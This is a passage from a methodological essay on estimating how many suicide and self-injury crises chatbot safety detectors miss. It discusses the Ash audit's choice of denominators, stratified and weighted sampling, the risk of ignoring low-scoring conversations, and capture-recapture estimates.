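*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and against treating a cautious upper bound as an estimate. It argues that analysts should use what they already know about the risk. Suppose two platforms run identical detectors, and one reads 600 unflagged conversations while the other reads 5,000. If neither finds a missed crisis, the upper bounds are 0.5% and 0.06%, and anyone who reads them as estimates will conclude that one detector is eight times worse. An informative prior could prevent that mistake, but a company that chose its own prior could largely determine the result. An audit report should therefore give the raw counts so that readers can redo the calculation.

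### The Ash audit

Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The chatbot can recommend a crisis line in conversation. Separately, a safety classifier scans the user's messages, first with a fast model that flags possible risks broadly and then with a language model that checks those flags. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The researchers counted a failure only when a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury and the user got no crisis resources from either the chatbot or the banner.

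The sample consisted of 10,000 conversations drawn at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A language-model judge evaluated each conversation four times, and psychologists then read those that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge runs, out of four, needed to flag a conversation | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
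| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as crises | 45 | 35 |
| Crises in which the user got no resources | 3 | 0 |

Two psychologists reviewed the conversations, agreed on 97% of them and referred the rest to a third psychologist. All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, it talked the user out of an urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources. That user had received resources a week earlier, received them again three days later, and left grateful feedback. The researchers were right to apply their definition consistently and count this conversation as a failure, though a clinician might not call it one.

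### Three failures and three denominators

The same three conversations produce very different failure rates.

| Denominator | Failure rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sampled | 0.015% | All conversations, nearly all of them harmless |
| 800 flagged by the judge | 0.38% | Conversations the judge found suspicious |
| 80 confirmed by psychologists | 3.75% | Confirmed crises that the classifier missed |

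In their methods section, Stamatis and colleagues define their main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed crises in which the user got no resources. By that definition, the rate is 3.75% (3 of 80 confirmed crises), with an exact interval of about 1% to 11%. Their results and abstract instead give 0.38%. That figure reached the public through MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, which reported that 3 of 800 conversations were "false negatives."

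The 800 is a poor denominator because it depends on how readily the judge flags conversations. All three failures came from conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three of its four runs. If the researchers had also used December's stricter rule in September, the judge would have flagged 482 conversations, and the rate would have been 0.62% with the same three failures. A judge that flagged conversations more readily would have lowered the rate without any change in the chatbot.

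Dividing by 80 comes closer to the rate a worried reader wants, but it still doesn't give the failure rate for all crises. It leaves out the crises that the classifier caught, whose users saw a banner, and including them would lower the rate. It also leaves out any crises that the judge overlooked, which could raise it.

The researchers tried to allow for those overlooked crises by dividing the three failures by the judge's sensitivity. At the lower limit of 54%, this gives about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. The calculation assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in conversations the judge overlooks than in those it flags. This is doubtful because the chatbot may well miss a message so obscure that the judge missed it four times. The calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the count of three, for which an exact interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8.

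### Six crises in 600 conversations

Clinicians read the random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results, so they could find crises the judge had overlooked. The 0.5% upper bound comes from applying the rule of three to all 600 conversations, but only six of them contained a crisis.

The audit's evidence on how often Ash fails people in crisis comes from six cases, with no failures. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 46%, and the one-sided upper limit is 39%. The audit therefore cannot rule out that Ash fails to offer resources in a third of crises, though its 77 successes in the 80 confirmed crises make so high a rate unlikely for the kinds of crisis the judge can find. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, Ash would have to succeed in 59 crises out of 59. At a prevalence of 1%, clinicians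 would need to read about 5,900 conversations to find that many.

Stamatis and colleagues write that the 0.5% bound is of the same order of magnitude as the 0.38% failure rate. This is a coincidence, because the bound is a share of all conversations and the failure rate is a share of those the judge flagged. Across 20,000 conversations, a rate of 0.5% would mean 100 failures, far more than the 3 to 5.5 the researchers estimate.

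They also found no failures among the 318 September conversations that the judge flagged in only one or two runs, so they report an upper bound of 0.94% from the rule of three. Psychologists cannot have read all 318, because only 276 conversations from September went to them. The classifier had flagged the others, so the users would have seen the banner, and those conversations could not count as failures whatever they contained. This bound is therefore evidence about the chatbot and the banner together and reveals little about either separately.

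### What the audit shows about the classifier

The audit was designed to test the whole system, so it leaves the classifier's own miss rate uncertain. The earlier estimate of 15% assumes that all 456 conversations flagged by both the classifier and the judge were real crises, but nobody checked them. If half were real, the classifier missed 26% of the crises the judge found. Psychologists confirmed only 23% of the conversations flagged by the judge alone, and if the same share of the 456 were real, the classifier missed 43%.

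The random sample suggests that 15% is too low. Six crises in 600 conversations imply about 200 in the full 20,000, of which the classifier missed at least 80, or 40%. Because six is a small number, the exact interval extends to about 430 crises, and with that many the classifier missed at least 18%. Either way, many of the 456 were probably false alarms, unless the two groups of reviewers applied the definition differently.

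The psychologists, who had already read 344 others, could have settled much of this by reading a random 100 of the 456. The researchers could also have reported how many of the six crises in the random sample the classifier caught, as they did for the judge and the chatbot. For users, a classifier that misses 40% of crises may be tolerable if the chatbot recognizes nearly all the ones it misses. The same classifier would be alarming if another company used it with a chatbot that recognized fewer of them.

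### The researchers' caveats and the company's interest

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that a random sample of 600 can only reveal failures that happen fairly often and may miss rare but serious patterns. They say they did not estimate the rate of missed risk among all conversations or among users who had not agreed to share their data. They also say their method covers only suicide and self-injury and would need separate validation for delusions, mania or eating disorders. They sampled only conversations of at least three messages, so the audit excludes anyone in crisis who wrote one message, got a reply and left.

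Slingshot has a large financial stake in the answer. According to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025), investors had put $93 million into the company. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and it helped fund a fifth's research. The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025) reported that Slingshot had not tested Ash in a clinical trial and had stopped marketing it as a therapy chatbot in September 2025, as scrutiny of such products grew. A company psychologist then told a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hearing that AI designed for well-being can bring enormous benefit "at low risk."

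None of this makes the counts wrong. The researchers published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate every rate above, which is more than most companies have done. Their interest in the result probably had more effect on which figure they put in the abstract, where they chose a denominator that makes the failures look rare.

### A false omission rate under another name

Researchers with no product to sell make the same mistake. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, studied 124,757 conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate. Like crises, abusive conversations on GitHub are rare. A small language model labeled each conversation toxic or non-toxic, and a second program picked out 1,874 labels that looked unreliable. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and changed 169 labels, 155 of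 them from non-toxic to toxic. The final dataset had 946 toxic conversations.

The researchers then audited the 122,883 conversations that the second program had not picked out. In a random sample of 4,800 that the model had labeled non-toxic, they found 4 toxic conversations. They report this as a false-negative rate of 0.083% (interval 0.023% to 0.213%) and conclude that the method misses very few toxic conversations.

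The 0.083% is a false omission rate, since nearly all of the 4,800 conversations in the denominator were harmless. Applying the audit formula to the published 4 in 4,800 gives about 102 missed toxic conversations among those that nobody reviewed. Adding the 946 already labeled gives a total of about 1,050, so the miss rate is about 10%, more than 100 times the reported 0.083%. The published interval corresponds to a miss rate of about 3% to 22%.

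That is the miss rate after human correction. The model alone also missed the 155 toxic conversations that the reviewers caught, so its own miss rate was about 25%. The reviewers in the audit were checking the model's labels rather than labeling blind, so they may have deferred to the model in borderline cases.

A 10% miss rate is respectable. Rahman and colleagues mainly wanted a large dataset with few wrong labels, so their estimate that 99.9% of the labels are right is relevant. If a platform used the same calculation to describe a suicide detector that missed one person in ten, readers would think it missed fewer than one in a thousand.

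### Reading private conversations

An audit also intrudes on the privacy of the people whose conversations it samples. Nearly all the conversations that reviewers read are harmless, and many are intimate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her case is a strong reason to check what detectors miss, because no one else could have noticed that she was suicidal. But people like her might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought strangers would read what they wrote.

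Asking for consent, as the Ash audit did, protects users but can bias the estimate. Suppose half of all crises involve users who opt in, and the detector catches 80% of those but only 60% of the rest, perhaps because more guarded people write less openly. An audit of the volunteers would give an estimate of 80% when the true figure is 70%, and reading more of their conversations would not correct the error. A platform could instead sample from all users and mention this in its terms of service, but few users read those, so most would not have knowingly consented. One compromise is to tell users plainly that reviewers may read a small random sample of conversations, let them opt out, and publish how many do. Auditors could also compare how often the detector flags users who take part and users who don't, which would give some warning if the groups differ without anyone reading more conversations.

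Removing names makes an audit less intrusive and protects users from exposure, but it also makes it harder to help someone whom the audit finds in danger. An ethics board at New York University exempted the Ash audit from the usual rules for research on people because the researchers used existing records and recorded the data in a way that did not identify anyone.

Stamatis and colleagues do not describe any attempt to contact the users in the three failed conversations. They studied stored conversations, so any immediate danger may have passed before a psychologist read them. But they knew what resources those users had received in earlier and later sessions, so the records were evidently still linked by user. A platform can keep such a link and hide it from the reviewers. A reviewer who finds someone in crisis could then report a case number, and the platform could contact the person without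 revealing their identity to the reviewer.

Before auditors read any conversations, the platform should decide what it owes a person whose crisis the detector missed. A reasonable minimum is the response the detector would have triggered, such as a banner or a message with crisis resources. The platform already considers that response appropriate for people in crisis, and withholding it because a human found the case instead of a classifier would be hard to justify. Auditors would have to read conversations within hours or days of their taking place for this to do much good. Helping the person does not distort the estimate if the reviewer has already recorded the miss.

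Anything more intrusive needs a stronger justification. A message that arrives days later reveals that someone has read the conversation, and a call to the police could be frightening or dangerous if the reviewer is mistaken. Slingshot warns its judge that flagging someone who is not suicidal is distressing and damages trust. But if a reviewer reads a specific plan for that night, privacy is a weak reason to do nothing. An auditing team therefore needs a clinician on call who can quickly decide whether to intervene.

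## Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

In the running example, auditors who sample at random read about 5,000 unflagged conversations for every missed crisis they find. Most detectors give each conversation a score, and one that scored just below the threshold is far more likely to be a missed crisis than one that scored near zero. Auditors can sample more heavily from unflagged conversations with higher scores, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. This can cut the reading by half or more, but it helps least with crises that the detector scores near zero, which cause most of the uncertainty.

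### Dividing unflagged conversations into bands

In stratified sampling, auditors sort the unflagged conversations into bands by score and draw a random sample from each band at its own rate. If band *h* holds *N*ₕ conversations, and the auditors read *n*ₕ of them and find *m*ₕ misses, then:

estimated missed crises = sum over bands of *N*ₕ × *m*ₕ / *n*ₕ

Adding the confirmed detections gives the total number of crises, and sensitivity is calculated as before. The score can come from the detector or from a separate model. A bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, because a human still decides whether each sampled conversation is a crisis.

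Suppose 10,000 of the 994,205 unflagged conversations scored near the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 misses, while the other 984,205 contain the remaining 50. About 1 in 67 of the near-threshold conversations is then a miss, compared with about 1 in 20,000 of the rest. Auditors who read 2,000 near-threshold conversations would find about 30 misses, each of which would count as five in the estimate of the total.

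If *p*ₕ is the share of band *h* that are misses, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = sum over bands of *N*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ

The factor (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) is zero when auditors read a whole band, because nothing about that band is left to estimate. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Neyman allocation gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of readings. It makes *n*ₕ proportional to *N*ₕ × *S*ₕ, where *S*ₕ is the standard deviation within the band, here √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The next table applies the variance formula to four ways of dividing 5,000 readings.

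| Division of the readings | Near threshold | All others | Standard error of the missed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 50 | about 4,950 | 199 |
| In proportion to misses | 3,750 | 1,250 | 199 |
| A rough compromise | 2,000 | 3,000 | 130 |
| Neyman allocation | 738 | 4,262 | 116 |

Sampling each band in proportion to its miss rate is no better than sampling at random, because reviewers then read too little of the larger band. Misses are about 300 times as common near the threshold, but the best sampling rate there is only about 17 times as high, roughly the square root of 300. This split, called Neyman allocation, puts 85% of the readings in the band where misses are rarest. It is as precise as about 15,000 random readings, but its standard error of 116 is still large when the true count is 200.

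A platform that hasn't reviewed all its flagged cases must also decide how to divide its labels (reviewers' decisions on single cases) between flagged and unflagged cases. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) show in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* that sampling flagged cases more heavily always narrows the interval for precision. The interval for recall is narrowest at a certain sampling rate and widens above it.

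### Giving each conversation its own chance

Auditors can also skip the bands and give each conversation its own chance of selection, based on its score. They then weight each miss they find by the inverse of that chance. A miss that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as 5, and one that had a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as 2,000. If πᵢ is the chance for conversation *i*, then:

estimated missed crises = sum of 1/πᵢ over the misses found

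This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. If the auditors select each conversation independently, its variance is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all the misses, including those they don't find. In the rough compromise above, the chances of selection are 1 in 5 near the threshold and 1 in 328 elsewhere, so each near-threshold miss adds 4 to the variance and each of the others adds 327. The 50 low-scoring misses therefore account for about 96% of the variance.

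*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates sums of money from administrative records, also derives a square-root rule, in this case for choosing which text a person should read next. If a model gives a text probability *f* of being in the category of interest, its chance of selection should be proportional to √(*f*(1 − *f*)) times the dollars the text represents. For a rare event, the square root is close to √*f*. A conversation with a 1% chance of being a miss should therefore be about 10 times as likely to be selected as an equally weighted one with a 0.01% chance, even though it is 100 times as likely to be a miss.

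Auditors can combine the two methods by weighting conversations within bands. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on 342,035 cases from an Amazon dataset. The classifier had got 0.44% of them wrong. With 500 labels, bands alone were 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, score weights alone 4.2 times and the combination 6.3 times. With 2,500 labels, score weights alone did slightly better than the combination. On a small breast cancer dataset, score weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted the errors poorly.

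### How many labels the bands save

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) ran the most relevant experiment in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, which argues for how to interpret European law's requirement that platforms report accuracy. They used 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. At least ten people had already labeled each comment for toxicity.

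To imitate a platform's detector, Wei and colleagues built a filter that removes comments based on ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic, but its recall was only 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. This is the false omission rate, though Wei and colleagues call it the false-negative rate, which is the miss rate and was 67%.

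They then hid the labels and simulated an auditor who reveals them one at a time. The auditor aimed to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, which would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. They trained a language model to score comments for toxicity and split the comments by score into eight bands of equal size. They labeled 50 comments per band as a pilot and used the results to divide the remaining labels among the bands.

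| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,247 |
| Bands from a simple word-based model | 1,242 |
| Bands from a language model | 940 |
| Ideal bands and division, which require knowing every label in advance | 353 |

Wei and colleagues describe the saving as up to half, but the saving with the language model was slightly more than half. They also calculated how many labels a random sample needs at other prevalences.

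| Prevalence in the pile | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 5.9% | 1,532 | 6,127 | 24,508 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Every figure in the "within 20%" column corresponds to finding roughly 90 positives. In the running example, only 0.02% of unflagged conversations are missed crises, so the same formula gives about 480,000 labels, or about 320,000 after correcting for the limited size of the pile. Even half that would be too many to read. Stratification may also save less for crises, because the comments in the main experiment were about 200 times as likely to be toxic as an unflagged conversation is to be a missed crisis. When Wei and colleagues used a stricter definition that made toxicity rarer, stratification still helped, but adding more bands did not, because each band then had too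 few pilot labels.

### The Reddit estimates

Wei and colleagues next applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums in December 2022. They labeled 400 visible comments per forum, 50 from each of eight bands. They could count the comments moderators had removed but couldn't read them, so they assumed every removed comment was a personal attack, which makes each recall figure an upper bound.

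| Forum | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Labels saved by stratifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 33% |

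The bound is informative for r/politics, where moderators removed at most a tenth of the attacks. It is barely informative for r/legaladvice, because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. If only a fifth of the removed comments were attacks, recall would be about 50% instead of 84%. The savings were smaller than in the first experiment, probably in part because Wei and colleagues had trained the scoring model on a different forum.

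The published intervals also look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the interval around 83.6% runs from 81.4% to 86.0%, but the 1.50% used to calculate that figure comes from only 6 attacks in 400 comments. A simple exact interval for 6 in 400, which ignores the modest gain from stratifying, would put the bound between about 70% and 93%. Wei and colleagues calculate that they would need about 5,000 labels to estimate the share of attacks in this forum to within 20%, yet they report an interval of within 17% using 400 labels. The broad ranking of the forums stays the same despite these problems.

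### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. Pinterest lists self-harm as one such policy area on its engineering blog.

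The chance that Pinterest samples an item on a given draw is proportional to this weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models, and the exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and scores affect selection. Pinterest normally sets both to 1. Facebook (2019) described a simpler version without a score, in which a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Someone auditing a crisis detector would set ν to zero, so that every conversation counts once.

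The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is zero. Items with no score get a substitute, such as that day's median score. A language model labels the sampled items, and a correction is available for its errors. Pinterest then weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability to estimate the prevalence of violations in what users saw. To get a miss rate, Pinterest would also have to count the violations its detectors caught.

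Unequal weights make a sample less informative than an equally weighted sample of the same size. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 items in a sample of 100 have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one item carries about half the total weight.

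Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, to find out how strongly scores should affect selection. Each sample had 10,000 items.

| γ | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 0.5% | not given | about 1.9 times the width at γ = 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% of the sample | baseline |
| 2 | not given | 8% | about 15% narrower |
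| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 times as wide |

At γ = 4, reviewers would find about ten times as many violations as at γ = 1 but learn much less about prevalence. An audit team that judged its sampling by the number of misses it found could easily make the mistake of choosing the higher γ.

When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it could not be used to detect the problem. They therefore recommend also tracking the number of violations found.

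Pinterest's simulation barely tests the problem of violating items with very low scores, because violating items had an average score of 0.8 and, by the published formula, practically none would score below 0.1. An item with a score of zero could still be sampled, but because the floor was one millionth, it would be about 200,000 times less likely to be drawn than a typical harmless item with the same number of views.

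Pinterest discloses its formulas, its typical settings and some relative results. In three unnamed policy areas, using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it says it can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence. It keeps the prevalence itself and the quality of its models for each policy confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the result. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) say Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and will reflect this in its next reports.

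### When the weights remove the bias

Weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the number of misses if every unflagged case has a known, nonzero chance of selection and reviewers label the selected cases correctly. Leipus (2026) explains in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* that unequal chances are not a problem in themselves, but that a plain average is biased when the chances are unknown or depend on something nobody recorded.

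The most common failure is giving some conversations no chance of being sampled. If auditors read only conversations that scored above 10%, weighting the sample can't account for a missed crisis that scored 2%. The same applies to conversations that users deleted before the audit, or that auditors leave out because nobody on the team can read the language. To be accurate, a report would need to state that the estimate covers only the remaining conversations.

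A conversation's chance of being selected becomes unknown when people depart from the sampling plan, for example when a reviewer skips long conversations or a manager adds a few that look worrying. Auditors can still read the added conversations and help the users, but they should leave them out of the estimate unless the original draw also selected them. Analysts sometimes cap very large weights to make an estimate more stable, but this brings back some bias, usually by undercounting the misses that were least likely to be selected.

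"Unbiased" means only that the estimated number of misses would be right on average over many repeated audits. A platform usually runs one audit, and the estimate from it can be far off.

### The conversations no model finds suspicious

Under the rough compromise, auditors read 2,000 near-threshold conversations and 3,000 of the other 984,205. The larger band contains 50 misses, so the sample of 3,000 has an 86% chance of containing none. If the auditors find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 984 misses in that band. If they find just one, they would estimate that the band contains about 328.

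Suppose they estimate the near-threshold band correctly, at 150 misses. Their result then depends on how many misses turn up among the 3,000.

| Misses found among the 3,000 | Chance | Estimated misses in both bands | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 150 | 84% |
| 1 | 13% | 478 | 63% |
| 2 or more | 1% | 806 or more | 50% or less |

True sensitivity is 80%, and none of these outcomes gives that figure. Reading more near-threshold conversations would not be enough to determine it. Even if auditors read all 10,000 and found 150 misses, they would know only that sensitivity is at most 84%. Adding the other band's upper bound of 984 misses gives a lower limit of 41%.

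Standard formulas hide this problem. If the sample from the larger band contains no misses, its estimated variance is zero, so the usual 95% interval reflects only the near-threshold band. It would typically run from about 102 to 198 misses, or a sensitivity of 80.2% to 88.7%. This reassuring interval narrowly excludes the true value and does not show that sensitivity could be far lower.

This happened with real data in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which tested several sampling methods on 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. The model gave 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled (about 3,560), the 95% intervals from the three methods that used scores to choose transactions contained the true rate only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. Coverage was this low even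 though all three methods mixed in some uniform sampling to guarantee every transaction a reasonable chance of being chosen.

Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of the 39 low-scoring frauds led to underestimates of both the fraud rate and its uncertainty. They left this dataset out of their efficiency comparisons, reasoning that a narrow interval is worthless if it usually excludes the true rate. Fraud was about eight times as common in this dataset as missed crises are among the unflagged conversations in the running example.

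*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that rarely write faulty code. When the sampling covered the failures poorly, weighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it if the sample happened to include one rare failure that dominated the result.

The Ash audit had a similar structure, with a language-model judge sorting the conversations. The judge left about 19,200 unflagged, and the random sample of 600 would have included roughly 576 of these, none of them a crisis. By the rule of three, the judge could still have missed up to about 100 crises, more than the 80 the psychologists confirmed.

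The crises in the least suspicious band are also likely to differ from those in higher bands. Someone who writes in a private code, as one Ash user did, or who asks a practical question without mentioning distress, may get a low score from every model. If developers trained the scoring model on the same examples as the detector, the two probably miss the same kinds of cases, and more of the detector's misses will have low scores. As a detector gets better at recognizing explicit statements, a larger share of its remaining misses will also fall in this band.

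### Letting early labels guide later ones

Neyman allocation requires knowing how common misses are in each band, which is what the audit is meant to estimate. The usual solution is a pilot, as in the toxicity experiment. But *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that dividing an experiment according to a small pilot can give worse estimates than dividing it equally, particularly when extreme outcomes are rare but influential, and missed crises are an extreme case of this.

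*When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the danger of a pilot that shows almost no variation in one group. Suppose auditors read 400 conversations from each band of the running example. They would expect 6 misses near the threshold, and the pilot from the larger band would have a 98% chance of containing none. If it contained none, the estimated standard deviation there would be zero, and the rule would send every remaining reading to the near-threshold band, even though the auditors knew less about the larger one.

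Wei and colleagues avoided this by adding one positive and one negative to each pilot's counts. In the running example, that would send about 97% of the remaining readings to the larger band, which is more than the ideal 85% but a much safer mistake.

Newer methods update the division as labels arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each band's variance from the range consistent with the labels so far, then uses those values to choose where to label next. A band with few labels has a wide range, so it keeps getting some labels even if nobody has found a miss there. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) examines when such updating is worthwhile, since noise in early variance estimates can cancel the gain from a better division.

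The evidence for adaptive sampling is mixed. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that, with 1,400 labels, adaptive weighting was 12.8 times as efficient as random sampling, while their fixed design was 9.3 times as efficient. They still favor a fixed design as a baseline for routine monitoring because it is simpler to run and relies on fewer assumptions. Wu and colleagues' adaptive method beat uniform sampling on five of the seven datasets where their intervals were reliable and did considerably worse on the other two.

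### Protecting the low-scoring band

The simplest safeguard is to reserve some of the readings for a uniform sample, which limits how large any weight can become. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates how often very reliable language models fail, calls this defensive sampling. If auditors use half of 5,000 readings on a uniform sample of the unflagged conversations, no miss they find can count for more than about 400 misses.

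*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) sets the mix by estimating how well the scores predict the model's errors, and moves toward uniform sampling when the predictions are poor. In a survey on presidential approval, sampling by a poorly trained model's uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both. The guarantee that the mixture is never worse than uniform sampling holds for large samples and depends on estimating the errors well. With one miss in 20,000 conversations, auditors would have very few errors to learn from.

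Auditors can also divide the low-scoring band using information other than the score. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) found in simulations that labeling outliers, meaning cases unlike the rest, gave better estimates of recall than labeling at random. For a chatbot, the user's history may be a more promising signal. A conversation that looks harmless is more worrying if the same person triggered a flag last week. Auditors could put such conversations in a separate band and sample it heavily, as long as they keep sampling the rest.

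Otherwise, the only remedy is to read more conversations. To show that the larger band contains at most 100 misses, auditors would have to sample about 29,500 conversations and find no misses, which would take one reviewer more than a year. If the band actually contained 50 misses, a sample of that size would include none of them only 22% of the time. Auditors could instead read 3,000 low-scoring conversations from each month's traffic and pool the results. After 20 months, they would expect to have found about three misses, provided that the detector and the way people write to the chatbot had not changed much.

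An audit report should give the raw counts for each band, whatever the design. A reader who sees "3,000 read out of 984,205, none found" can work out that the estimate may be missing up to 984 crises, but couldn't tell this from a sensitivity of 84% alone.

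## Inferring the unseen from the overlap of two detectors

Auditors who read unflagged conversations at random may need years to find enough misses. Capture-recapture avoids that reading by using the number of crises that two detectors both found to estimate how many they both missed. A platform that already runs two detectors can do the calculation in a minute, but the estimate is right only if the detectors find crises independently. If they tend to find the same easy cases, they will look much more sensitive than they are.

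### From fish to conversations

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. Suppose a biologist nets 300 fish, marks them and puts them back. In a later catch of 200 fish, 120 are marked. Marked fish make up 60% of the second catch, so they probably make up about 60% of all the fish, and the total is about 300 / 0.6 = 500.

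On a platform, two detectors take the place of the two catches. Suppose reviewers confirm 300 crises found by detector A and 200 found by detector B, including 120 found by both.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 120 | 180 |
| A missed | 80 | unknown |

Let *N* be the total number of crises, and let *s* and *t* be the sensitivities of A and B. A finds *a* = *sN* crises and B finds *b* = *tN*. If B is just as likely to find a crisis that A found as one that A missed, the number they share is *m* = *stN*. It follows that:

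sensitivity of A = *m* / *b* = 120 / 200 = 60%

sensitivity of B = *m* / *a* = 120 / 300 = 40%

total crises = *ab* / *m* = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The last line is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) derives it from the expected overlap in the same way, and applies a modern version of the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict. Together the detectors found 380 different crises, so by the estimate above, both missed about 120. A's estimated sensitivity is the share of B's confirmed finds that A also found. B's finds therefore serve as a test set for A, and the quality of that set limits the quality of the estimate.

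The formula breaks down when the overlap is very small. If the detectors share no finds, the estimated total is infinite. Chapman's correction, published in 1951, avoids this by adding one to each count:

total crises = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's estimate is 499 crises, with a 95% interval of about 456 to 542. If the detectors had found 30 and 20 crises and shared only 4, the estimate would be 129, with an interval from 46 (the number already found) to 213. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate can be too low when the overlap is small, so even this wide interval may understate the total.

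The same arithmetic works for text. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) ran two automatic searches, one by keyword and one by meaning, over a sample of 2,000 prediction markets (questions that people bet on). The keyword search flagged 49 markets, the meaning search flagged 56, and both flagged 30 of the same ones, which gives an estimated total of 91 relevant markets (interval 78 to 104). The keyword search appears to have found about 54% of them. The study treats the 91 as a diagnostic rather than a count, because the estimate is too low when both searches tend to flag the same markets.

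### What the calculation assumes

The detectors must search the same closed population, meaning the same conversations over the same period. Suppose the 500 crises are spread evenly over four weeks, but A runs only in the first three and B only in the last three. A would find 225 and B 150, with 60 found by both, so the estimated total would be 563 instead of 500.

Staff must also match the two lists correctly. Matching is easy when both detectors flag conversations, but harder when one of them is a set of user reports that name a person. If staff failed to link 20 of the 120 shared cases, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600, and A's sensitivity would appear to be 50%.

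The estimate requires that neither list contain false positives. If 60 of A's false alarms were wrongly confirmed as crises, the estimated total would again be 600. A's estimated sensitivity would still be 60%, because it depends only on B's finds, but B's estimated sensitivity would fall from 40% to 33%. A careful platform can reduce both matching errors and false alarms by checking its records.

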